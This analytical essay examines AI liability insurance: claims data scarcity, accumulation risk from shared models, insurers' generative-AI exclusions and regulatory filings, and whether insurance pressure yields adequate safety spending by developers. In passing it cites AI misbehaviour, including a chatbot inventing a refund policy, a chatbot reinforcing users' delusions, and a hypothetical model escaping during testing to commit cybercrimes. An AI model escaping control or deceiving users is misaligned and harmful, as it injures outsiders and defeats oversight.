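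Even the number of AI lawsuits is uncertain. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports just over 700 generative AI lawsuits in the United States between 2020 and 2025, while CSIS cites an estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI in 2025 alone. The two figures presumably count different things, and an insurer would need to know which is closer to the claims its own policies cover.

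The losses also vary widely. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over false statements in its AI search summaries. Both cases involve false statements by an AI system, but the amount claimed from Google is more than 100,000 times what Air Canada paid. An insurer could correctly predict how many false statements its clients' systems will make and still lose money because of one of them.

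### More adopters, but older data

Faster adoption would ease the shortage of claims data, because an insurer with 10,000 clients learns more in a year than one with 100, and it also collects more premiums. But insurers' interest in fast adoption is easily confused with an interest in fast improvement of AI itself, which affects them differently.

An insurer would do very well if thousands of businesses adopted the same agent and kept using it unchanged for five years, because its income would grow and it could correct its prices as claims arrived. If those businesses switched to a much more powerful model every few months, the insurer would still collect premiums, but its claims data would come from systems that its clients no longer used.

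AI is currently changing at close to the second pace. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At this rate, it grows roughly tenfold during a one-year policy for a client that keeps upgrading. If a claim takes 18 months to reach the insurer, it grows 32-fold in that time.

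This doesn't necessarily make the client ten times as risky. A better model may make fewer mistakes with refunds, but the client may also trust it with more, perhaps negotiating with suppliers or moving money between accounts. The insurer can't tell from last year's claims whether the client's expected loss has gone up or down.

Trout and colleagues see some advantages in this. If old claims data loses its value quickly, established insurers can't use it to keep out new ones. They also estimate that AI companies take about eight months to build a system, release it and learn from its failures, compared with about ten years for carmakers. Safety improvements could therefore spread faster than they did in cars, if somebody collects the lessons.

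Rapid change in AI systems may suit AIUC better than the insurers behind it. AIUC sells testing, which clients need more often when their systems keep changing. The insurers bear the loss if a premium agreed in January is too low for the risk by June. They could protect themselves by requiring clients to get approval before upgrading, or by adjusting the premium every quarter. Waiting for approval would slow clients' adoption of new models and might also delay security fixes. In this respect, an insurer's interest in predictable risk conflicts with fast AI progress, even though the insurer still wants more customers.

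### Care and activity

Harm depends on how carefully a company uses AI and how much it uses, which economists call care and activity. For a driver, care is how safely they drive each mile, and activity is how many miles they drive. Trout thinks insurers often find care harder to assess than activity, and therefore harder to encourage. Trout's argument that crude insurance prices can still reduce harm therefore depends on those prices affecting how much companies use AI.

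The argument works only if the premium rises with the activity. Suppose an insurer charges every developer of customer-service agents $2,500 for each 100,000 conversations. A developer that would otherwise earn $2,000 from another 100,000 conversations won't take them on. But if the insurer sets the premium by company revenue, as many cyber insurers did, a large bookshop pays the same whether its agent handles a hundred conversations or a million, so the premium gives it no reason to use the agent less.

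Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge by actual AI use, ideally with data from the companies that supply the models. Those companies can count a client's requests and see how often their filters block one. Premiums would then reflect the amount of use much more accurately, but a careless developer would still pay the same rate as a careful one unless the insurer also measured care. The flat rate could even shift business to the careless developer, which saves money on safeguards and pays no more for insurance.

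Rough figures show why the amount of use matters. Trout and colleagues report an AIUC analysis of public data suggesting that AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell by roughly 80%. Trout and colleagues caution that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions, and think the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

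An insurer that charged a fixed price per use would have seen its premiums grow twentyfold over those two years. Incidents quadrupled, so if claims had risen at the same rate, its loss ratio would have fallen by 80%. Competitors would eventually have forced the price down, but until then the insurer would have profited from both faster adoption and safer use, even though the total number of incidents rose.

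## Why insurers exclude AI, and what that does to adoption

Growing AI use brings premiums only to insurers that agree to cover AI. An insurer can instead protect itself by excluding AI errors from its policies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 building firms and expects to pay $2 million a year in claims for their AI errors. Checks costing $600,000 would prevent half the errors and leave the insurer $400,000 better off. Excluding AI errors from every policy would cost almost nothing and save the full $2 million, as long as few clients cancelled. But the exclusion would not make the builders' AI more reliable, and the builders and the people they harm would bear the losses.

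Insurers exclude AI partly to save money on ordinary claims and partly because they fear that one fault in a popular AI model could lead to more claims at once than they could pay.

### One fault, a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure costing $1 million. The expected annual loss is $10,000 per client, or $10 million in total.

If the failures are unrelated, about ten clients will claim in a typical year, and the number will exceed 21 less than once in 1,000 years. Suppose instead that all the clients rely on the same model and that the only danger is a fault in it, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year and would hit every client. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other.

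The insurer needs enough money for the bad year before it comes. Premiums supply some of it, and investors have to set aside the rest. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the figures before expenses are:

| | Unrelated failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | $21 million | $1 billion |
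| Premium needed per client | $10,800 | $83,300 |

Few clients would pay $83,300 to cover an expected loss of $10,000. Accumulation risk alone makes the cover unaffordable. More claims data wouldn't lower the price, because the insurer in this example already knows the odds exactly.

Most real clients face some risk from a shared AI model and some from their own mistakes. If a tenth of each client's risk came from the shared model, a year with $1 billion in losses would happen about once in 1,000 years. An insurer with $100 million would still go bankrupt that year. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, says insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

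This complicates the claim that insurers gain when more businesses adopt AI. If failures are unrelated, growing from 1,000 clients to 10,000 makes an insurer's results steadier, and a very bad year costs about a third more than average instead of twice the average. But if all 10,000 rely on one model, the worst year costs $10 billion. So an insurer may want more businesses to adopt AI and still turn away one that uses the same model as its existing clients.

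Insurers can limit accumulation risk without refusing to cover AI altogether. They can set low policy limits or spread their clients across different models, although there are only a handful of leading models. Even insurance written for AI may exclude failures in a model that many clients share, as Trout and colleagues recommend. Insurers have survived shared failures in ordinary software, such as CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024.

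A single client's AI can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective products. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan point out on the website of the law firm Slaughter and May that it may then be unclear how many claims the client has. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 errors costing $20,000 each, and the client pays the first $5,000 of each claim and the insurer pays the rest, up to $1 million per claim. If the errors count as one claim, the insurer pays $1 million. If they count separately, it pays $15 million, unless the policy also caps the yearly total.

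### The Berliner test

Insurers have a standard checklist for judging whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out its nine criteria in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied them to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The Geneva Association, a think-tank whose members are insurance company chief executives, published their paper.

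| Criterion | What the insurer asks | Result for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses happen by chance? | Hard to tell without better testing |
| Maximum possible loss | Could the insurer survive the worst case? | Fails |
| Average loss | Is a typical loss moderate? | Fails |
| Loss frequency | Are there enough losses to estimate the odds? | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
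| Information asymmetry | Does the client know far more than the insurer? | Fails |
| Adequate premiums | Can a price cover the costs and still attract buyers? | Small firms may not be able to afford it |
| Acceptable limits | Is the cover large enough to be useful? | Insurers may offer too little |
| Public policy | Does the insurance fit society's values? | Harmful or biased content is a concern |
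| Legality | Does the law clearly allow it? | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

CSIS's key judgments list maximum loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry as the criteria that generative AI fails, but its main text lists average loss instead of loss frequency. The main text is right, since Jia and colleagues single out maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry in their own summary of the research. CSIS also says in the main text that generative AI passes one of the nine criteria, which is probably loss frequency.

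Confusing a shortage of claims data with the size of the worst possible loss matters because waiting fixes only the shortage. The worst possible loss grows as more businesses come to depend on the same models.

CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure and expects the others to become easier to fix once insurers can see how their clients use AI. That is probably true of pricing, but it is less convincing for the worst case. An insurer that knew which model every client used could avoid taking too many clients with the same one, but it couldn't make that model's failures independent across clients.

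CSIS also overstates how unpredictable average losses are. It says the same failure, an AI system confidently producing false content, caused losses ranging from Air Canada's 812 Canadian dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, and another of CSIS's examples, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, involved fraudsters who used AI to imitate the firm's executives. An insurer could cover chatbot errors without covering copyright claims or fraud, which would narrow the range of losses it faces.

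The Geneva Association (2025) concedes in the full report that the ratings are a matter of judgement, and offers them as a basis for discussion. It judges older kinds of AI, which sort or predict things within a narrow task, to be fairly insurable. For generative AI, it urges insurers to start with small trial products instead of waiting for perfect data.

### From silence to exclusion

Most insurers' ordinary policies still don't mention AI, so they may cover some AI accidents by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons. Clients may have to argue for this coverage after an accident, however. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, said that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks.

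Insurers now have standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy language for much of the American market, published the exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, arising from generative AI. A second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a client's products or completed work.

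The phrase "arising out of" makes these exclusions broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a building contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may be able to refuse the whole claim. Courts have not yet settled how broadly the wording applies.

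W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance and errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anybody. An accountant could therefore lose cover because a client alleges that a chatbot wrote the bad advice, even if the accountant wrote it all.

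Berkley's wording also excludes claims about a company's policies for managing AI and about its failure to spot AI-generated content from others. A company that checks everything its AI produces therefore loses the same cover as one that checks nothing, and both have a reason not to disclose that they use AI.

### Filed, approved and used

American insurers usually have to file new policy wording with state regulators. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* relays that the insurers feared billions of dollars in claims. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are also among the more than 60 insurers that have filed AI exclusions.

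The number of insurers involved overstates how broad the movement is. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings in an analysis by the data company Insuraviews of filings from January to late April 2026. Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents.

Regulators have rarely refused insurers' requests to exclude AI. They approved more than 80% of them, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved only a little over 41% of filings but refused fewer than 1%. Many of the rest were probably still awaiting a decision. Insuraviews' figures imply that regulators approved at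 least 97% of the filings they had decided. When they refused one, it was often because the wording was too broad or didn't define generative AI properly.

Approval only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which the insurer may save for its riskiest clients or never use. AIG told regulators that AI claims would probably increase, but says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

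The best available count is therefore of state filings rather than policies. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force, meaning that insurers could use them. One insurer filing one form in 49 states can create 49 records. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeats the figure of 2,369, but that figure counts filing records, so it doesn't support the title's claim about policies. The number of policies with an exclusion could be far higher or lower.

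A table from CSIS adds only weak evidence that insurers are retreating from AI. It pairs 14 AI dangers with eight types of insurance, and about 80% of the 112 combinations are excluded. But the table is adapted from work that Aon published in 2023, two years before the ISO exclusions existed. Many of the gaps are also ordinary divisions between policies, since employment insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover patent infringement, with or without AI.

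Insurers seem to be withdrawing from the largest losses first. About 40% of the AI exclusions that Insuraviews examined were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a claim exceeds the limit of the client's main policy. If a company has a $1 million main policy and a $10 million excess policy that excludes AI, it will get at most $1 million after a $5 million AI accident. This pattern fits a fear of accumulation better than a general dislike of AI, since a chatbot's wrong refund would rarely cost enough to reach the excess policy.

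The market was still in transition in autumn 2026. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions (E&O) policies, and that most clients hadn't checked theirs.

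Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, says that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies harder to sell, and that some insurers may charge extra to cover AI instead of excluding it. Lawyers for policyholders also insist in Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026) that clients can negotiate over the exclusions. Negotiation will help a large company with a good broker more than a small business, which usually has to accept the standard wording.

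Lam reasonably defends exclusions by arguing that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover a client at all. A roofing company that loses cover for its chatbot is still covered if a worker drops a tile on a passer-by. An insurer that could not exclude the chatbot might refuse to cover either risk.

### Do businesses stop using AI?

CSIS argues that AI adoption will "undoubtedly slow" if insurers exclude AI at upcoming renewals, because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as effectively prohibited. It compares this to 2012, when the United States and its European allies stopped most tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their liability insurance. Iran's oil exports then fell sharply.

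That worked because nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance, but nobody checks a furniture shop's policy before it starts using a chatbot. The comparison fits a company selling AI to hospitals or banks much better, since business customers often require their suppliers to prove they are insured. Without cover, such a company could lose sales even if it were willing to take the risk itself.

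Businesses want AI insurance, but that doesn't show that a lack of it holds back adoption. In February 2025, Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at businesses in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues find this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. People often say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do.

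Every business in the survey already used generative AI, so the survey left out any that had not adopted it because they couldn't get insurance. When asked what made AI hard to introduce, 36.5% named a shortage of skilled people and 34.2% named problems with data. Insurance wasn't among the answers they could choose, so the results can't show whether it was an obstacle.

The survey suggests that many businesses don't know whether their insurance covers AI. More than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed their existing insurance covered generative AI. Some may have been right, since many policies didn't mention it, but an exclusion can't discourage a business from adopting AI if the business doesn't know about it. Jia and colleagues also found that severe failures increased demand for insurance, while frequent minor ones did not necessarily do so. Businesses seem to want protection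 mainly from large losses, which insurers are most reluctant to cover.

Businesses kept adopting AI while insurers were filing exclusions. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 contracting industry leaders, cited by Rosanes, 38% reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025. Contractors are relevant because 3,955 of the 4,078 filing records concern types of insurance that they and other small businesses commonly buy. A McKinsey survey across industries found that 71% of organisations used generative AI in 2025, up from 33% in 2023, but both figures are from before the exclusions took effect.

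The contractor figures don't prove that exclusions are harmless. They measure impact rather than adoption, and AI use might have grown even faster with better insurance. Clients also feel the effect of an exclusion only when they renew their policies or when an insurer refuses a claim. Still, if missing cover came close to prohibiting AI use, we would expect to see some sign of that by now. Insurers don't seem to expect it to stop adoption either. In the Lloyd's Market Association's survey, 86% of underwriters predicted that their clients would use more AI over the next two to three years.

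Insurance may not be enough to persuade some businesses to use AI. In the Geneva Association's report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine thinks some Japanese firms may avoid high-risk uses even when they can get cover, because they want to see how their peers get on first.

For most small firms, going uninsured is probably more attractive than giving up AI. The furniture shop in the earlier example paid $10,000 a year to insure an expected loss of $7,000. Suppose the agent saves the shop $30,000 a year, and the shop is a limited company with $200,000 in assets. It can't lose more than it has, so a data leak would cost it $200,000 instead of $500,000. Without insurance its expected loss is:

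0.05 × $40,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $4,000

Going without insurance makes the agent $6,000 a year cheaper on average. The owner might dislike a 1% chance of losing the business, but probably not enough to give up $30,000 a year. The total expected loss is still $7,000, but $3,000 of it falls on the customers whose data leaks and on anyone else the shop owes money. Suing the AI developer may not help the shop much, because developers' contracts commonly cap their liability to business customers at a year's fees.

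Exclusions could have more effect at large companies, by influencing the people who run them. If a company's directors' and officers' insurance has Berkley's exclusion, a director who approves an AI project may have to rely on the company to pay for a lawsuit over it, or pay personally if the company fails. Directors in that position might reject a project that would be good for the company. If exclusions slow adoption, they will probably first affect board decisions and sales to cautious customers.

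### Can exclusions make AI safer?

An exclusion may lead some firms to take more care, because removing insurance should reduce moral hazard. A company with $50 million in assets that learns it must pay for its AI's mistakes has a good reason to test the AI properly. But a firm has to know about the exclusion and have enough to lose. The furniture shop above bears only $4,000 of the $7,000 expected loss, so it would not pay $5,000 a year for a safeguard that prevented the whole loss.

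Insurers could also use exclusions to push firms towards safety standards, by offering to remove the exclusions in return for good practice. The Insuraviews analysis predicts that some AI exclusions will be blanket and others will make exceptions for AI use that clients disclose and that can be audited. Those exceptions would give clients a reason to keep records and allow audits. Cyber insurers did something similar with multi-factor authentication after the ransomware losses.

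Whether a client will accept an audit in return for restored AI cover depends on what the insurer charges for that cover. Suppose the audit costs $10,000 a year and the client's expected loss from the excluded AI risks is $30,000 a year. If the insurer restores the cover without raising the premium, the client has an expected gain of $20,000 from passing the audit. If the insurer charges $30,000 for the cover, the client pays $40,000 to avoid an expected loss of $30,000, and only a very cautious client would agree. The insurer could charge less if the audit led the client to fix faults, because the expected loss would fall.

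Blanket exclusions may also help companies such as AIUC and Armilla, which test clients' AI before covering it. A business has little reason to buy separate AI cover when its ordinary policy includes AI by default. Once an exclusion removes that cover, the business has to buy specialist insurance or go without. If the specialists' tests work, some of their new clients will become safer. The history of cyber insurance offers some support for this, because exclusions there helped create a large specialist market. But that market took about twenty years to mature, by CSIS's estimate, and still doesn't reliably reward good security.

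Insurers would find it hard to extend even a generous exception to failures in a shared model. An audit can show that a lender checks its AI's decisions and keeps good records, but it can't show that the model is free of a fault that would affect thousands of other businesses on the same day. The lender can't repair the model, and the insurer still can't afford $1 billion of losses in one year. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to keep excluding such losses, however careful their clients become.

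## How much safety investment insurance pressure would produce

An insurer that covers part of the losses from an AI disaster has more reason to prevent it than one that excludes it, but it loses no more than the policy limit. The amount of safety spending insurers would bring about therefore depends on how their losses compare with everyone else's.

### What counts as enough

A company spends enough on safety if it continues until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm to anyone, including strangers. If it stops sooner, it leaves worthwhile precautions unused. If it goes further, the money would do more good elsewhere. In symbols, the right amount of spending *x* is the one that minimises

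*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident after spending *x*, and *H* is the total harm it would do.

If a company considers only its own money, and the most it can lose is an amount *A* smaller than *H*, it instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*. An insurer does the same with its policy limit in place of *A*.

Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $50 billion of harm. Its owners have $20 billion to lose, and its liability policy covers up to $300 million. Each $35 million a year it spends on safety halves the remaining chance of the accident. These figures are invented, except the policy limit, which is close to a real one.

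| Yearly spending | Chance of accident | Worth to society | Worth to the developer | Worth to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $35 million | 1% to 0.5% | $250 million | $100 million | $1.5 million |
| Second $35 million | 0.5% to 0.25% | $125 million | $50 million | $750,000 |
| Third $35 million | 0.25% to 0.125% | $62.5 million | $25 million | $375,000 |
| Fourth $35 million | 0.125% to 0.0625% | $31.3 million | $12.5 million | $188,000 |

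Society would want the first three steps. The developer would pay for two of them, and the insurer, acting alone, for none.

The gap is wider for precautions that limit the damage from an accident instead of preventing it. Suppose an emergency shut-off would reduce the harm from $50 billion to $30 billion. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, the shut-off is worth $200 million a year to society. It is worth nothing to the developer or the insurer, because the developer would still lose its $20 billion and the insurer would still pay $300 million.

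If an accident bankrupts a developer, any money it saved by skipping precautions goes to the victims, so precautions effectively cost it slightly less than it spends on them. Trout notes that this effect is small when accidents are unlikely. With a 1% chance of an accident, each dollar spent on safety costs the developer about 99 cents.

### An insurer's stake comes on top

An insured developer has more reason to prevent a serious accident than its insurer does. If the $50 billion accident happens, the insurer pays its $300 million and the developer still loses everything. The first step in the table is therefore still worth $100 million to the developer, and it is worth another $1.5 million to the insurer. If the insurer can see the precaution and cuts the premium accordingly, the developer will act as though the step were worth $101.5 million, which is about 41% of the step's value to society,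 compared with 40% without insurance.

Insurance affects a developer's incentive to prevent accidents more when the accidents are smaller, and it can weaken that incentive. An uninsured developer would bear the whole loss from a $200 million accident, so halving a 1% annual chance of one would be worth $1 million a year to it. If the developer is insured, nearly all of that benefit goes to the insurer. The developer then has the same incentive only if halving the risk lowers its annual premium by $1 million.

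Insurance can increase the total that an AI company and its insurer stand to lose only when the harm is more than the AI company could pay. Below that level, it only moves the loss from the AI company to the insurer and creates moral hazard.

A much larger policy would close more of the gap. With a $20 billion limit, the insurer would value the first step at $100 million, and the two companies together would value it at $200 million. But the developer has little reason to pay more than $200 million a year for a policy that would compensate only its victims, which is the usual argument for making cover compulsory.

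Insurers might not be able to supply much more than that anyway. Trout finds that the largest property and liability policies have limits in the low billions, and that no company seems to have more than $20 billion of such cover in total.

### What developers have insured

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover, according to CSIS. Its insurers would probably lose less than that in a disaster. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout for any single claim below the total for a year.

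Anthropic has already had a loss too big for its insurance, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS says Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own balance sheet and is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement, which leaves open whether it paid part. Even if OpenAI's entire $300 million in coverage had been available for a claim of that size, it would have paid only a fifth.

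Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to avoid shareholder lawsuits later, so the warning about coverage isn't a forecast, but it matches what insurers say about their own limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack both the money and the expertise to cover such losses.

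A developer that can't find enough cover could set up a captive, an insurance company it owns. This would barely change the sums above. If the developer moves $1 billion into a captive, its owners still have $20 billion to lose, and no outsider has a new reason to inspect its models unless the captive buys reinsurance from another insurer. The captive might still help victims, since the developer couldn't easily spend the reserved money on chips.

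### Contracts that leave the loss with customers

The insurers of businesses that use AI could together lose far more than the developer's own insurer. This accumulation risk makes them exclude such losses. Even when they do pay, developers' contracts make it hard for them to recover the money from the developer.

Suppose a hospital pays a developer $200,000 a year for an AI agent, under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. The agent makes a billing error that costs the hospital $5 million. If the hospital's insurer pays, it can usually sue the developer in the hospital's place, but with no better rights than the hospital had, so it recovers at most $200,000. Because the developer bears at most 4% of the loss, a $1 million fix doesn't seem worth making, even though it would save the insurer almost five times as much.

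CSIS says these caps push risk from developers to deployers, and from deployers to consumers. Large customers can sometimes negotiate the caps. Sellers reports that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses without limit. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend some customers against copyright claims. Developers will evidently accept more liability when doing so helps them sell their products.

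A contract also binds only the people who sign it. If the hospital's agent sends a stranger's medical records to a newspaper, the stranger may be able to sue the developer for the full harm, because they never agreed to the cap. Caps therefore weaken developers' reasons to protect customers more than their reasons to protect outsiders. But outsiders have no contract to negotiate, and they usually find it harder to prove who was at fault.

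### Polluters that could not pay

The best evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from pollution, which often costs more to clean up than the polluter is worth. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in hazardous American industries, apparently because a small company has little for victims to seize.

Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to arrange financial cover for clean-up costs that they might otherwise have avoided by going bankrupt. His 2019 study is one of the main pieces of evidence Trout cites. After the change, small producers' environmental records improved substantially, much of their production moved to larger companies with better records, and some of the most expensive drilling stopped.

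This supports the idea that insurance helps most when a company can't pay for its own harm. But part of the improvement probably came from careless producers leaving the business, not from producers taking more care. A similar rule for AI might make the industry safer by shrinking it, which isn't what sellers of AI insurance promise.

Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks, mostly at petrol stations. Michigan had a public fund that paid for cleaning up leaks, and owners paid the same whatever the condition of their tanks. When the fund closed, owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20%.

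The tank research shows that insurance priced by risk works better than insurance at a flat rate. It doesn't show that either is safer than no insurance, because Michigan's tank owners had cover both before and after the change in pricing. Trout therefore goes a little too far in counting it as evidence that insurance for catastrophic pollution reduces harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can also learn a lot about a tank's risk from its age and material, but nobody has found equally good warning signs for AI models.

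The results for ordinary pollution are less encouraging. Trout cites two studies of Chinese companies. Shiyi Chen and colleagues found that liability insurance worsened companies' environmental performance, which they attribute to moral hazard. Beibei Shi and colleagues found that it reduced emissions, but the effect was weak at best.

The difference between the American and Chinese results makes sense if insurance mainly helps by adding money that the polluter doesn't have. A factory that can pay for its ordinary leaks already has a reason to prevent them. Insuring it doesn't increase the money at stake, and its insurer probably won't spend much on inspecting small leaks. This explanation is a guess, since the countries, companies and laws differ in many other ways.

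### How much the largest developers could pay

To test whether AI developers are more like the small oil producers or the solvent factories, Trout asked if a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt them. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because most of their value lay in staff and software, and their survival would depend on whether investors stayed calm.

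Those estimates used figures from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By June 2026 its valuation had reached $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A company with that much money could pay for the whole $50 billion accident in the earlier example, so it would value the first precaution at the full $250 million even without pressure from insurers.

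Victims might not get all of that money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If an accident bankrupted the company, its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

Victims also could not collect the $965 billion valuation, because most of it reflects the future profits investors expect, which could vanish after a disaster. The owners would bear that loss, so they still have a reason to be careful. In a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that Trout discusses, a company that fears losing its future profits in a lawsuit may even take more care than is best for society.

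Trout concludes that a shortage of assets isn't the main reason large developers would underinvest in safety. The newer figures strengthen that conclusion for accidents costing $20 billion. But Trout chose that number because insurers could plausibly cover it, and a disaster could cost far more. If an AI system helped to cause a million deaths, and a court valued each life at $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion, more than any developer could pay. Ten trillion dollars is ten times Anthropic's valuation and about nine times the $1.1 trillion of spare capital that Trout reports for all American property and casualty insurers together.

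The wealth of the biggest developers also weakens insurers' bargaining position. A small company may have to accept an insurer's safety conditions because it can't risk going without cover, but a developer with $131 billion can lose a $300 million policy without much financial harm. Insurers still have some influence because business customers often ask for proof of insurance, but the developer can get that from the least demanding insurer.

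### Where customers already demand safety

A developer may invest in safety for reasons that have nothing to do with courts or insurers. Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and how badly, and gives examples of each kind for advanced AI:

| | A customer suffers | An outsider suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work |
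| Rare, and over $100 million | A coding agent's error shuts down a major technology platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers notice small, frequent failures and can take their business elsewhere. A developer whose models invent fewer facts will sell more, so it has a good reason to fix the problem even if nobody sues, and insurers can add little. Pressure from customers works less well when they can't see the danger. Trout mentions users whose delusions a chatbot has gradually reinforced, and users who don't know how developers handle their data.

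Customers are a weaker safeguard against rare disasters. A company that runs a technology platform would care a great deal about an error that shut the platform down, but it can't learn from experience which coding agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of making such an error.

Outsiders can't pressure a developer by refusing to buy its products. If a model escapes during a test and robs a bank that has never dealt with the developer, the bank can only sue. A developer might neglect this risk even if its customers are satisfied, so liability matters more here, and liability insurance could too. Trout therefore sees the greatest potential for insurers in rare disasters that harm outsiders, although these are also the losses that insurers most want to exclude.

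The table can make small accidents look less important than they are. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the best-known large payment for AI harm so far, compensated outsiders for many small wrongs.

### Racing for market share

Even a developer that can pay for all the harm it causes may rush a product out. Suppose a month of extra safety tests costs $10 million and halves the chance of a $50 billion accident, from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would save the developer an expected $250 million in damages. But a rival would win customers worth $400 million in profit during that month, so the developer skips the tests.

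Most of that $400 million isn't a cost to society, because the rival gains what the developer loses. Customers lose something by waiting a month or using their second choice, but probably much less than $400 million. In the earlier formula, competition raises the developer's cost of safety far above the cost to society.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that more safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company is willing to host outside evaluators but will join a wider slowdown only if the rest of the industry does.

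Developers that are losing money may face even more pressure to skimp on safety. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company more likely to fail from low profits than from lawsuits takes less care than its limited assets alone would explain. Trout cites research that found worse safety records among financially weak companies, including airlines.

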